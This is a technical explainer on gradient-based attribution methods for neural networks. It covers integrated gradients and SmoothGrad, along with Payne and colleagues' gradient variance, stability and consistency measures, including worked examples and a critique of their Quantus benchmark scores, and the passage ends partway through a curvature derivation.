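# Variance, stability and consistency as quality measures for gradient-based explanations

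## What is a gradient-based explanation, and why does its quality need measuring?

A neural network computes its output, such as a score for the class "dog", from an input, such as an image, and many internal values called parameters, which training has adjusted. Reading the parameters does not reveal why one image scored high and another low. A gradient-based explanation addresses that question using the network's derivatives, the rates at which the output changes as the values it depends on change. It gives each pixel, or each component or parameter of the network, a number called an attribution for its importance to the output.

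Derivatives are easy to compute because training uses the same procedure. But they can differ sharply between two images that no person could tell apart, and there is no list of correct attributions to check them against. Researchers therefore measure how much the gradients vary around an input, how stable an explanation is when something small changes, and how closely repeated computations or retrained models agree. These measures are usually called "variance", "stability" and "consistency". Some researchers also use the same statistics as explanations themselves.

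### From a derivative to a saliency map

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 1$ has two inputs. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.005. The rates of change, 3 and −0.5, are the partial derivatives of $f$, and together they form its gradient, the vector (3, −0.5). A linear model's gradient is the same at every input and consists of the model's weights.

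On this reading $x_1$ is six times as important as $x_2$. But for the input (1, 10), $x_1$ adds 3 to the output and $x_2$ subtracts 5. The output is more sensitive to $x_1$, although $x_2$ contributes more to it. Both statements are correct, and this example illustrates much of the disagreement between explanation methods.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the idea over to image classifiers. A deep network's score $S_c$ for a class $c$ is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

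$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ has one entry per pixel and colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry, kept the largest of the colour values at each pixel, and drew the result as a heatmap, the saliency map. One backward pass through the network is enough. The maps clearly contain something about the picture: with a colour-segmentation step on top, they located objects with a 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation task, although the network had trained on image labels only. (The winner, with more supervision, reached 29.9%.)

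The linear approximation is accurate only near $I_0$, and how near depends on the network. For example, the gradient of $f = x_1x_2$ is (1, 1) at the point (1, 1), but (3, 1) at the point (1, 3).

### Five attribution methods

Most later methods combine gradients from more than one point. Below, $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature of the input $x$, and $x'$ is a baseline, a reference input, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of information.

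- Plain gradient: $\dfrac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$. This is the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in one feature, and a saliency map shows its absolute value.
- Gradient times input: $x_i\,\dfrac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$. Multiplying by the feature's value turns a sensitivity into a contribution, exactly so if the model is linear.
- Integrated gradients: $(x_i - x'_i)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplying by the distance the feature travels.
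- Expected gradients: $\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\!\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\dfrac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$, with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) replaced the single baseline with an average over many, normally drawn from the training data.
- SmoothGrad: $\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}$, with $\varepsilon_k$ drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averaged the gradients of $n$ copies of the input, each with random noise added.

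Integrated gradients is a remedy for saturation. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates the problem with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises by 0.993 between the baseline $x' = 0$ and the input $x = 1$, but the curve is almost flat by the end, with a gradient of only 0.034. The plain gradient and gradient times input therefore both make the feature look nearly irrelevant, even though it produced the entire change. Integrated gradients returns the full 0.993 because it averages the gradient along the path from baseline to input, which includes the steep part of the curve. Its attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

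Integrated gradients requires a baseline, and changing it can change the attributions even when the model stays the same. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey get attributions of (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). Expected gradients avoids the need to pick one baseline by averaging over many drawn from data, though the result still depends on that data. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object that this gives a poorly suited baseline as much weight as a good one.

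SmoothGrad is a response to noise. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image in small steps towards a copy with a trace of random noise. Every image on the way looked the same to a human and the network classified all of them correctly, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. Averaging calmed the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best by eye, with little visible gain beyond 50 copies. The average belongs to a slightly different model, though: as Sarpong and Commey show, averaging signed gradients over the noise gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of $f$. (Their own formula for SmoothGrad takes absolute values before averaging, unlike the original, and they note that this breaks the identity.)

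These methods are old by the standards of the field, but Sarpong and Commey still include all five in their comparison, and they describe integrated gradients as the most widely used path-based method. New variants continue to appear, including *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). One reason to stay with the simpler methods is that they need less computation. A plain gradient takes a single backward pass and SmoothGrad takes one per noisy copy, while integrated gradients typically needs 20 to 300 steps along its path.

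### Inputs, activations and parameters

The two-input model has the general form $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, which one can differentiate with respect to its weights and bias as well as its inputs. The input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, and the parameter gradient is $(x_1, x_2, 1)$. At the input (1, 10), the output is therefore ten times as sensitive to a change in $w_2$ as to the same change in $w_1$. At the input (10, 1), it is ten times as sensitive to $w_1$. An attribution for a weight therefore means little unless one specifies the inputs it is for. One can also differentiate the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, instead of the output.

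A deep network's hidden units compute intermediate values, called activations, between input and output. In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez treat activations as transformed inputs, so the attribution formulas for inputs apply to them unchanged. Conductance, for instance, is the part of an integrated-gradients attribution that flows through one hidden unit. Parameters differ from activations because they stay fixed from one input to the next, and changing them changes the model. Payne and colleagues object that conductance and similar methods add up attributions along a path in input space and assign the total to a neuron, without ever varying a parameter.

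Other researchers are also interested in the parameters themselves. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes attempts to split a model's weights into components according to their causal role in the computation. An early method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, relied on gradient-based attribution.

### Why there is no answer key

Unlike a classifier's predictions, its attributions have no labels to check them against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that there are as many unknown importance values as features, but only one prediction to constrain them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 unknowns, and the completeness axiom supplies one equation. Researchers add further axioms, such as requiring that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions, but Wang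 and colleagues caution that satisfying the axioms may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

Attribution methods disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that each method answers a different question because it fixes its own baseline, path or kind of perturbation, and they do not conclude that some of the methods are wrong. This is reasonable, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether the network based its prediction on the dog in an image or on the grass.

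Without ground truth, researchers first judged explanations by eye. Smilkov and colleagues looked through a random sample of 200 images and asked whether the highlights fell on the object. Visual inspection can easily mislead, however. Some methods multiply the map by the input, which copies the picture's edges into the explanation. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez demonstrate this in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions* with an artificial test pattern that comes out looking like the photograph. Researchers have ground truth only when they plant a known shortcut in the training data and verify that the model uses it. They can then check whether the explanation ranks the shortcut near the top, but this test covers only shortcuts somebody thought to plant.

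Explanations must therefore be judged by indirect properties. One family of tests concerns faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Another concerns steadiness. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) hold that attributions should not change much when a small change to the input leaves the network's decision the same. Smilkov and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, which is that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might accurately describe how the network decides. If so, the noisy explanation is correct and a smoother one hides part of how the network decides.

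### Comparing lists of numbers

Two explanations are two long lists of numbers. Each of the usual ways to compare them leaves something out.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. It is 0.71 for (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (1, 0) and (5, 0) because it ignores length. The size expected by chance depends on the number of entries. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size, so even a value of 0.1 would be far above chance.

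Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only the order of the entries. The attributions (9, 5, 1) and (90, 6, 2) have a rank correlation of 1. Swapping the top two entries in one of them lowers it to 0.5, and completely reversing the order in one of them lowers it to −1. Often only the top of the list matters, and then the Jaccard index is more useful. It is the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union. If one explanation picks out pixels A, B and C and another picks out B, C and D, they share two pixels out of four, so their Jaccard index is 0.5.

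The coefficient of variation of a single attribution computed several times is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. Three runs that give 8, 10 and 12 have a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 10, so the coefficient is 0.2. Runs that give −1, 1 and 3 have the same standard deviation but a mean of 1, so the coefficient is 2. Attributions can be positive or negative, and many are close to zero, so a large coefficient can result from a tiny mean rather than unusual scatter.

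Most of the averages in this field are estimated by Monte Carlo sampling, which means evaluating a quantity at random points and taking the mean. A stability score estimated this way therefore varies with the points drawn. For example, the derivative of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, and its true average between 0 and 1 is 1. Three random draws of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.12, 0.75 and 2.43, with a mean of 1.10. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many.

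### One word, several quantities

Readers who see "stability" or "consistency" in this literature should check the formula first. In *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, Payne and colleagues sample gradients from a ball around the input and define "stability" through the angle between each gradient and the offset from the input to the sampled point. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses the word for three measures of how much an explanation changes when the input changes. The two definitions give different results for the linear model from the beginning. Its gradient is (3, −0.5) at every point in the ball, so the plain-gradient explanation never changes and is as stable as possible in the second paper's sense. Under Payne and colleagues' definition, its stability is zero because offsets in opposite directions cancel.

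These terms have other meanings too. Tran and colleagues claim that their method has greater "stability", by which they mean lower variance across baselines. Their theorem assumes that each baseline's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, but the weights they use come from a masking test. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* treats gradient fluctuations along the path as random noise and derives an "attribution variance" from that noise. In the theory of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features by rules from game theory, "consistency" is the axiom that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the first model must not be smaller. The "flow consistency error" in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) measures whether a path through input space follows a learned flow and, according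 to the paper, gives no basis for ranking attribution methods.

The most important quantities need separate labels. The gradients come from a ball around an input or parameter value, and the locality radius, in the first three rows, is the radius of that ball.

| Label | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Gradient variance | Variance of each gradient entry over the points sampled within the locality radius |
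| Gradient-offset stability | Payne and colleagues' "stability": mean cosine between the gradient at a sampled point and the offset of that point from the original |
| Gradient-direction consistency | Payne and colleagues' "consistency": mean cosine between the gradient at a sampled point and the gradient at the original point |
| Perturbation stability | How little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly; the commonest meaning of "stability" |
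| Rerun consistency | Agreement between explanations computed repeatedly for the same input and model |
| Retraining consistency | Agreement between explanations from models trained again with another random seed or data sample |

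## How are gradient variance, stability and consistency defined, and how do they behave on images?

In *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, Payne and colleagues define these measures by generalizing expected gradients, a method that averages gradients over points on the lines between an input and many reference images. One can instead take gradients from any region of the input space and compute other statistics as well as their mean.

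### The average gradient over a ball

Let $F$ be the model, $S$ a set of inputs, and $p_S$ a probability density over that set. The starting point is the average gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_S[\nabla F] = \int_S \nabla F(x)\,p_S(x)\,dx$$

With a uniform density, this is the plain average over the volume of $S$. The set that matters most here is the ball $B_\rho(x_0)$, which contains every point within the locality radius $\rho$ of the input $x_0$. Payne and colleagues call the average over this ball "local integrated gradients":

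$$\frac{1}{V_n(\rho)}\int_{B_\rho(x_0)} \nabla F(x)\,dx$$

Here $n$ is the number of input values and $V_n(\rho)$ is the volume of the ball. As $\rho$ shrinks towards zero, the average approaches the plain gradient at $x_0$. A larger $\rho$ includes gradients from inputs that look less like the original. As with SmoothGrad, the result is the gradient of a blurred version of $F$. The two methods differ only in the shape of the blur.

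This integral can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so Payne and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, with one backward pass per sampled point. The other statistics reuse the same gradients, so they need almost no extra computation.

### The formulas

Gradient variance is the spread of the sampled gradients around their mean:

$$\text{Variance}(S) = \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[(\nabla F)^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}_S[\nabla F]\right)^2$$

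The squares apply entry by entry, so a colour image gets one variance for each colour channel of each pixel.

Gradient-offset stability compares the gradient at a sampled point $x$ with the offset $x - x_0$, the arrow from the original input to that point:

$$\text{Stability}(S, x_0) = \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{(x - x_0)\cdot\nabla F(x)}{\lVert x - x_0\rVert\,\lVert\nabla F(x)\rVert}\right]$$

Gradient-direction consistency replaces the offset with the gradient at the original input:

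$$\text{Consistency}(S, x_0) = \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{\nabla F(x)\cdot\nabla F(x_0)}{\lVert\nabla F(x)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla F(x_0)\rVert}\right]$$

Stability and consistency are both mean cosines, so they don't depend on the length of the gradients. Payne and colleagues intend stability to show whether the input is a local optimum of the model, and consistency to show whether nearby gradients agree with the gradient at the input.

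They then write down a general form that is supposed to contain everything above:

$$\int_S A(F, x)\,p_S(x)\,dx$$

The attribution function $A$ can be any quantity computed at each point. Setting $A = \nabla F(x)$ gives the average gradient, and setting $A$ to one of the two cosines gives stability or consistency, in which case $A$ also depends on $x_0$. Gradient variance requires two integrals of this kind, or an $A$ that already includes the result of the first, because the deviation at each point is measured from the mean gradient over the whole set.

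### A worked example

As an example, the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ has gradient $(2x_1, 3)$, which is (2, 3) at the input (1, 0). We use four points at distance 0.5 from this input, in the axis directions, instead of a random sample.

| Sampled point | Offset | Gradient | Cosine with the offset | Cosine with (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (3, 3) | 0.707 | 0.981 |
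| (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (1, 3) | −0.316 | 0.965 |
| (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (2, 3) | 0.832 | 1 |
| (1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (2, 3) | −0.832 | 1 |

The mean gradient is (2, 3), the same as the gradient at the input. The first entries are 3, 1, 2 and 2, with a mean squared deviation of 0.5, and the second entry never changes, so the gradient variance is (0.5, 0). Stability, the average cosine between each gradient and its offset, is about 0.098. Consistency, the average cosine between each gradient and the original gradient, is about 0.986.

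Ranking by variance puts $x_1$ above $x_2$, but ranking by gradient reverses the order. The output depends strongly on $x_2$, and this dependence is the same everywhere, so its variance is zero. Anyone who reads a variance map as a map of importance will miss features with a large and steady effect.

The vertical pair of points contributes nothing to stability because the two cosines cancel. The rest comes from the bend in $x_1$, which links stability to curvature.

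Variance also depends on the units of the output. Multiplying $F$ by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 but leaves stability and consistency unchanged, because they are cosines. Variance can be large even when consistency is at its maximum of 1. For $F = e^{x}$ at $x = 0$, with samples at −2 and 2, the gradients are 0.14 and 7.39. Their variance is about 13, but their consistency is 1 because both are positive.

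### The sign of stability

Payne and colleagues describe an input as stable if the gradients at the sampled points "point back toward the input", but the formula gives such an input a negative score. A gradient points uphill, so around the maximum of $F = -(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, every gradient points back to the centre, opposite to the offset, and the stability is −1. Around the minimum of $F = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, every gradient points outwards and the stability is +1.

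Whether a score of +1 is desirable therefore depends on $F$. If $F$ is the loss, +1 marks a point where the error is lower than at nearby points, which fits the ordinary sense of "stable". If $F$ is the score for the class "dog", +1 marks an image with a lower "dog" score than any nearby image.

A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the cosines average to zero both at the origin of the saddle $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which rises in one direction and falls in the other, and for a linear model, which has no optimum.

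Consistency is undefined at smooth optima, the points that stability is meant to detect. The gradient there is zero, which makes the denominator of the cosine formula zero. Software often returns 0 in this case, but that is a programming convention and carries no information about the model.

### What the average loses

Payne and colleagues present expected gradients as a special case of their average gradient, and integrated gradients as a special case of expected gradients. However, the average gradient omits the difference between input and baseline, which is a factor in both methods.

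The function from the worked example shows the drawback of this. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), the average gradient along the straight line between them is (1, 3). Integrated gradients multiplies this by the difference (1, 0) and returns (1, 0), which adds up to 1, the change in the output. The plain average adds up to 4 and gives most of the credit to $x_2$, which has the same value at both ends.

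The plain average therefore lacks completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients satisfies completeness for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, and their proof needs the factor. Payne and colleagues write that any axiomatic properties of their measures would depend on a good approximation of the integral, but a better approximation cannot provide completeness, since even the exact average lacks it. The general form could include the factor if $A$ could depend on the reference image as well as the sampled point, but their formula for the average gradient omits it.

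Benchmark results in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* suggest that this loss matters in practice. One test on synthetic data keeps the features that a method rates as positive and replaces the others with their means. Expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, the plain gradient 0.10 and a random ranking 0.03, where higher is better. When the test used only the absolute size of the attributions, the plain gradient did much better, scoring 0.84 against 0.91 for expected gradients and 0.59 for the random ranking. The comparison shows that a gradient's sign alone is a poor guide to whether a feature pushed the output up or down, but it does not isolate the effect of the missing factor, because the plain gradient also comes from a single point rather than a path.

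### From cosines to coloured maps

As defined, stability and consistency each give one number for a whole image. To map them by pixel, Payne and colleagues apply the cosine formula to each pixel separately. They take the pixel's red, green and blue values in pairs and treat each pair as a vector with two entries. The cosine between two vectors for the same two colours measures their agreement at that pixel. They display each cosine in the colour left out of the pair, so the red–green cosine appears in blue, green–blue in red, and blue–red in green.

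Suppose the gradient at one pixel is (1, 2, 0) for red, green and blue in the original image, and (1, 2, −1) at a sampled point. The red–green cosine is 1, the green–blue cosine is 0.89 and the blue–red cosine is 0.71. The map therefore shows the pixel with full blue, slightly less red and noticeably less green. A bluish pixel in a consistency map is easy to misread, because it means that the red and green channels agree best.

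The change from whole images to colour pairs also alters what the numbers mean:

- A pixel with a tiny gradient counts as much as one with a huge gradient. A patch of background that hardly affects the prediction gets the highest possible consistency as long as its gradient keeps pointing the same way.
- Chance agreement is much larger. Two random directions in a plane typically have a cosine of about 0.7 in size, against 0.003 for whole images. Averaging 500 independent samples brings this down to about 0.03.
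- Undefined values become more common. If a reference image has the same red and green values as the original at some pixel, the red–green offset there is zero and has no direction. This can easily happen where both photographs are pure white.

Payne and colleagues also changed how they draw the maps. Earlier papers usually took absolute values, merged the colour channels, clipped extreme values, rescaled the result and multiplied it by the photograph. Payne and colleagues keep the channels apart and leave out the photograph. Their unsigned version shows absolute values from dark to bright, while the signed version starts from mid-grey, brightening for positive values and darkening for negative ones. (Variance cannot be negative, so it needs only the unsigned version.)

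Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) had noticed the same problem. They found in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* that naive visualisations may not reflect the attributions faithfully and can mislead. The new procedure is an improvement, but it still clips and rescales. If the rescaling stretches each map from its lowest value to its highest, a map whose values all lie between 0.97 and 1 will show as much contrast as one whose values run from −1 to 1.

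### Where the sample points lie

For the ImageNet pictures, Payne and colleagues drew a line from the input to each of 100 reference images. They picked 5 random points on the part of each line inside the ball, 500 in total. The formulas assume that points are sampled uniformly from the ball, and this sampling is very far from uniform.

In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface. With 150,528 input values, half the points drawn uniformly from the ball lie in the outermost 0.0005% of the radius. Points on the lines are instead spread evenly over distances from zero to the edge of the ball, or to the reference image if that is closer.

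The offsets also differ in direction. Uniformly drawn offsets look like television static and are almost perpendicular to one another. Offsets to two reference images share a component because the same original is subtracted from both references. If the original and the two references were mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between the two offsets would be 0.5.

Sampling this way makes sense because a blend of two photographs is probably closer to the network's training data than a photograph with added noise, and Payne and colleagues cite the worry that unnatural inputs produce meaningless gradients. But the scheme changes the statistics, stability most of all. A linear model has a stability of zero when offsets in opposite directions cancel, whereas this scheme only samples towards each reference image, never in the opposite direction. For the linear model with gradient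 (3, −0.5), offsets of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give cosines of 0.99 and −0.16, and therefore a stability of 0.41, even though the model has no optimum.

Payne and colleagues name sampling as their main limitation, because the number of points needed for a good approximation grows, they write, exponentially with the radius. This seems too pessimistic for the cosine measures. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the mean of 500 independent draws has a typical error of at most 0.045, whatever the radius or the dimension. The five points on each line are not independent, and if they all gave the same value, the effective sample size would be 100 and the bound 0.1. Variance has no such bound, since a few extreme gradients can dominate it. The more serious problem is that drawing more points along the same kind of lines only makes the estimate for those lines more precise, and does not make it converge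 to the value for the ball.

### The ImageNet pictures

Payne and colleagues used images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a pretrained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier with 34 layers. They computed each statistic at radii of 1, 500 and 2000.

Interpreting these radii and comparing results across papers requires knowing the scale of the pixel values, which the paper does not give. A distance of 1 spread over 150,528 values is a typical change of 0.0026 per value. If the values run from 0 to 1, that change is invisible, since it is less than one brightness step of an ordinary digital image. The greatest possible distance between two images on this scale is 388, so balls of radius 500 and 2000 would both contain every possible image. If the values run from 0 to 255, the greatest distance is almost 99,000, and even a radius of 2000 is fairly local.

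Payne and colleagues report what they saw in the maps:

- The average gradient looks noticeably different at different radii, and its signed and unsigned versions bring out different colour patterns.
- Gradient variance gives pictures that are "significantly more salient" than the average gradient, meaning that the object stands out better.
- Stability gives recognisable pictures only at the small radius. They suggest that at larger radii the input is probably no longer a local optimum.
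- Consistency shows at which pixels the gradients at nearby images agree or disagree with the gradient at the original.

These are all visual impressions, and "significantly" does not refer to a statistical test. The impression about variance is plausible, but it has a simple explanation, which is that larger gradients tend to fluctuate more. If one pixel's gradient varies between 9 and 11 and another's between 0.09 and 0.11, the first has 10,000 times the variance, though both fluctuate by 10%. Because variance squares the fluctuations, it exaggerates the contrast between pixels with large and small gradients, and this alone could make an object stand out.

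The explanation for stability is harder to accept. An ordinary photograph is not usually an optimum of the class score, since its gradient is not zero. A zero gradient would produce a blank saliency map. The network is nearly linear very close to such an image, so the stability under uniform sampling should be close to zero.

One-sided sampling is another possible explanation. At a white pixel, every reference image is at most as bright, so all the offsets point towards darker values. If the gradient points towards brighter values, the cosines are all negative. At a mid-grey pixel, some references are brighter and others darker, so the cosines mostly cancel. The map will therefore have strong values where the photograph is very bright or very dark and weak values in between, even if the network's gradient has the same direction at every pixel. At a large radius, the gradients change direction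 and the pattern fades. If this is what happens, part of the recognisable picture comes from the photograph, which is the same fault that Payne and colleagues found with multiplying by the input. Repeating the experiment with uniform sampling, or with offsets in both directions along each line, would show whether this explanation is right.

### Trained and untrained networks

Payne and colleagues also compared the fully trained ResNet-34 with a randomly initialised copy. They plotted histograms of all the attribution values for two images, one of a goose and one of a dog. They report a clear distinction between the trained and untrained networks, and different patterns at small and large radii. They suggest that such histograms might one day help diagnose training.

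The difference is reassuring, but it is a minimal requirement. Training changes the size of a network's gradients, so histograms of the average gradient or the variance would differ even if the maps had the same shape. The cosine measures do not depend on size, so a difference in them is more informative. Still, the comparison covers only two images, and the paper gives no numerical measure of the distance between the histograms.

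A histogram also discards position, so shuffling all the pixels of a map leaves its histogram unchanged. A stricter test would randomise the network's parameters step by step and check whether the map for a given image deteriorates. In *Quantus*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) treat such tests as a separate category of evaluation, called randomisation.

### The Quantus scores

Quantus is an open-source Python library with more than 30 metrics for explanations. Payne and colleagues used it to compare their new measures with established methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The scores are averages over the full test set for a pretrained ResNet-18, with 100 sample points for each new measure. Selected scores are listed below, rounded.

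| Explanation | Radius | Pixel flipping | Faithfulness correlation | Max-sensitivity | Sparseness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | – | 0.231 | 0.048 | 0.130 | 0.590 | 6.30 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | – | 0.283 | 0.032 | 0.133 | 0.439 | 6.60 |
| Feature permutation | – | 0.165 | 0.143 | 0.199 | 0.557 | 6.39 |
| Deconvolution | – | 0.309 | −0.006 | 0.00000002 | 0.514 | 6.49 |
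| Local average gradient | 1 | 0.245 | 0.022 | 1.133 | 0.508 | 7.59 |
| Local average gradient | 1000 | 0.237 | 0.018 | 1.339 | 0.464 | 7.67 |
| Gradient variance | 1 | 0.344 | 0.043 | 0.786 | 0.570 | 7.41 |
| Gradient variance | 1000 | 0.277 | 0.036 | 1.121 | 0.461 | 7.65 |
| Stability | 1 | 0.282 | 0.010 | 1.425 | 0.416 | 7.74 |
| Stability | 1000 | 0.280 | −0.004 | 1.020 | 0.418 | 7.74 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.280 | −0.005 | 0.310 | 0.102 | 8.00 |
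| Consistency | 1000 | 0.282 | −0.004 | 1.170 | 0.398 | 7.77 |

Pixel flipping replaces pixels in order of their attribution and tracks the prediction score. A good ranking makes the score drop quickly, so lower values are better in Quantus. Gradient variance at radius 1 has the highest value, 0.344, which makes it the worst method in the comparison on this metric. It could be mistaken for the best because higher is better for most faithfulness metrics.

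Faithfulness correlation masks random groups of features and correlates the resulting outputs with the attributions of the masked features. Quantus gives the metric's range as −1 to 1, with higher values better. Stability and consistency score between −0.005 and 0.010, which is practically no correlation. Gradient variance scores better than the plain gradient and close to integrated gradients, although it does poorly in pixel flipping, which also measures faithfulness.

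Feature permutation does best on both tests, and a related method, feature ablation, comes second. Both methods replace features and measure the change in output, so they have an advantage on tests that also replace features. The comparison lacks a random ranking, which would have been a useful baseline for pixel flipping. The four scores for stability and consistency lie between 0.280 and 0.282, and with faithfulness correlations this close to zero, 0.28 may be chance level.

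Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation found across random small perturbations of the input, so lower is better. The new measures score between 0.31 and 1.42, against 0.12 to 0.20 for the established methods other than deconvolution. By this metric, the stability measure is among the explanations in the table most sensitive to small input changes. The comparison may be unfair to the new measures because they rely on random sample points. If each recomputation draws new points, the explanation changes even when the input does not. Quantus also leaves explanations unnormalised by default for this metric, so differences in scale between the methods may affect the scores.

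Deconvolution, which modifies the backward pass, has a sensitivity of practically zero but the lowest faithfulness correlation of all the methods. A method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect sensitivity score of zero.

### What sparseness and complexity reveal

The last two columns measure how concentrated an explanation is. Quantus defines sparseness as the Gini index of the absolute attributions, which is 0 when all entries are equal and approaches 1 when a single entry holds the whole total. Complexity is the entropy of the entries' shares $p_i$ of that total. DEEL-AI's software documentation page *Complexity* gives the formula as $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, with lower values being better.

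The new measures all score higher on complexity than the established methods, but this may partly reflect a difference in the number of entries. Complexity is measured as entropy, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of entries. For a CIFAR-10 image, the maximum is 6.93 with one value per pixel (1,024 entries) and 8.03 with separate colour channels (3,072 entries). The established methods score between 6.3 and 6.7, while the new measures all score above 6.93 and so must have more than 1,024 entries.

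The sparseness scores suggest that the established methods had one value per pixel. Integrated gradients and gradient variance at radius 1 are about equally sparse (0.590 and 0.570), but their complexities differ by 1.11, which is close to the logarithm of 3 (1.10). Almost the whole gap therefore comes from counting three channels instead of one, so comparing complexity between the two groups is meaningless.

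Among the new measures, consistency at radius 1 has a complexity of 8.00, just below the maximum, and a sparseness of only 0.10, so nearly every pixel in its map gets about the same value. This also explains why it has the best sensitivity score of the group, since a map that flat can't change much. Consistency at this radius hardly distinguishes one pixel from another, though it may well describe how the network behaves around an image as a whole.

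The stability scores look even worse. A map of 3,072 independent random numbers from a normal distribution would have an expected sparseness of 0.414 and an expected complexity of 7.746. The stability maps scored 0.416 and 7.744 at radius 1, and 0.418 and 7.740 at radius 1000. This does not prove that they are noise, because neither metric depends on where the values are in the map. But averaging many cosines that mostly cancel would produce a distribution like this, and the near-zero faithfulness correlations fit the same explanation. A simple way to check would be to compute each map twice with fresh sample points. If the two versions do not resemble each other, the maps contain mostly sampling error.

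Payne and colleagues note that there is no broad consensus on reliable attribution metrics and that each metric is sensitive to its own settings. They do not claim that the scores favour their measures. Hedström and colleagues give the same warning about their own library and show that the choice of replacement value for masked pixels can change the ranking of methods. They are equally sceptical of judging explanations by eye.

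### Later use

The later work that uses these statistics comes from the same group, so it is not an independent test of the image results. A companion paper at the same conference, *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, extends the statistics from inputs to a network's weights. The formulas are also the main contribution of Payne's dissertation, *Leveraging Latent Fields for Accurately Attributing Model Behavior*, which proposes using them to train networks and to make networks unlearn things.

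Other researchers have continued to use different measures. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares methods on six network architectures by max-sensitivity and two related metrics, and reports that the middle half of its own method's scores never overlaps with that of any competitor. Variance maps also predate Payne and colleagues' version. VarGrad, a companion to SmoothGrad in standard software, takes the variance of an attribution over noisy copies of the input. If the attribution is the plain gradient, this is their gradient variance with inputs drawn from a Gaussian instead of the ball.

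## What property of a model do the three statistics pick up?

The three statistics mostly measure the model's curvature. The gradient at a nearby point differs from the gradient at the input only if the model curves somewhere in between, and at a small radius the amount of curvature determines gradient variance, gradient-offset stability and gradient-direction consistency. Payne and colleagues do not derive this, but the derivation takes only a few lines.

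### The three statistics at a small radius

Let $g = \nabla F(x_0)$ be the gradient at the input, $\lVert g\rVert$ its length and $u = g/\lVert g\rVert$ its direction. The Hessian $H$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of second derivatives, and its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the $i$-th entry of the gradient changes as the $j$-th input moves. A sampled point has the form $x_0 + rv$, where $r$ is its distance from the input and $v$ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. To first order, the gradient there is

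$$\nabla F(x_0 + rv) \approx g + rHv$$

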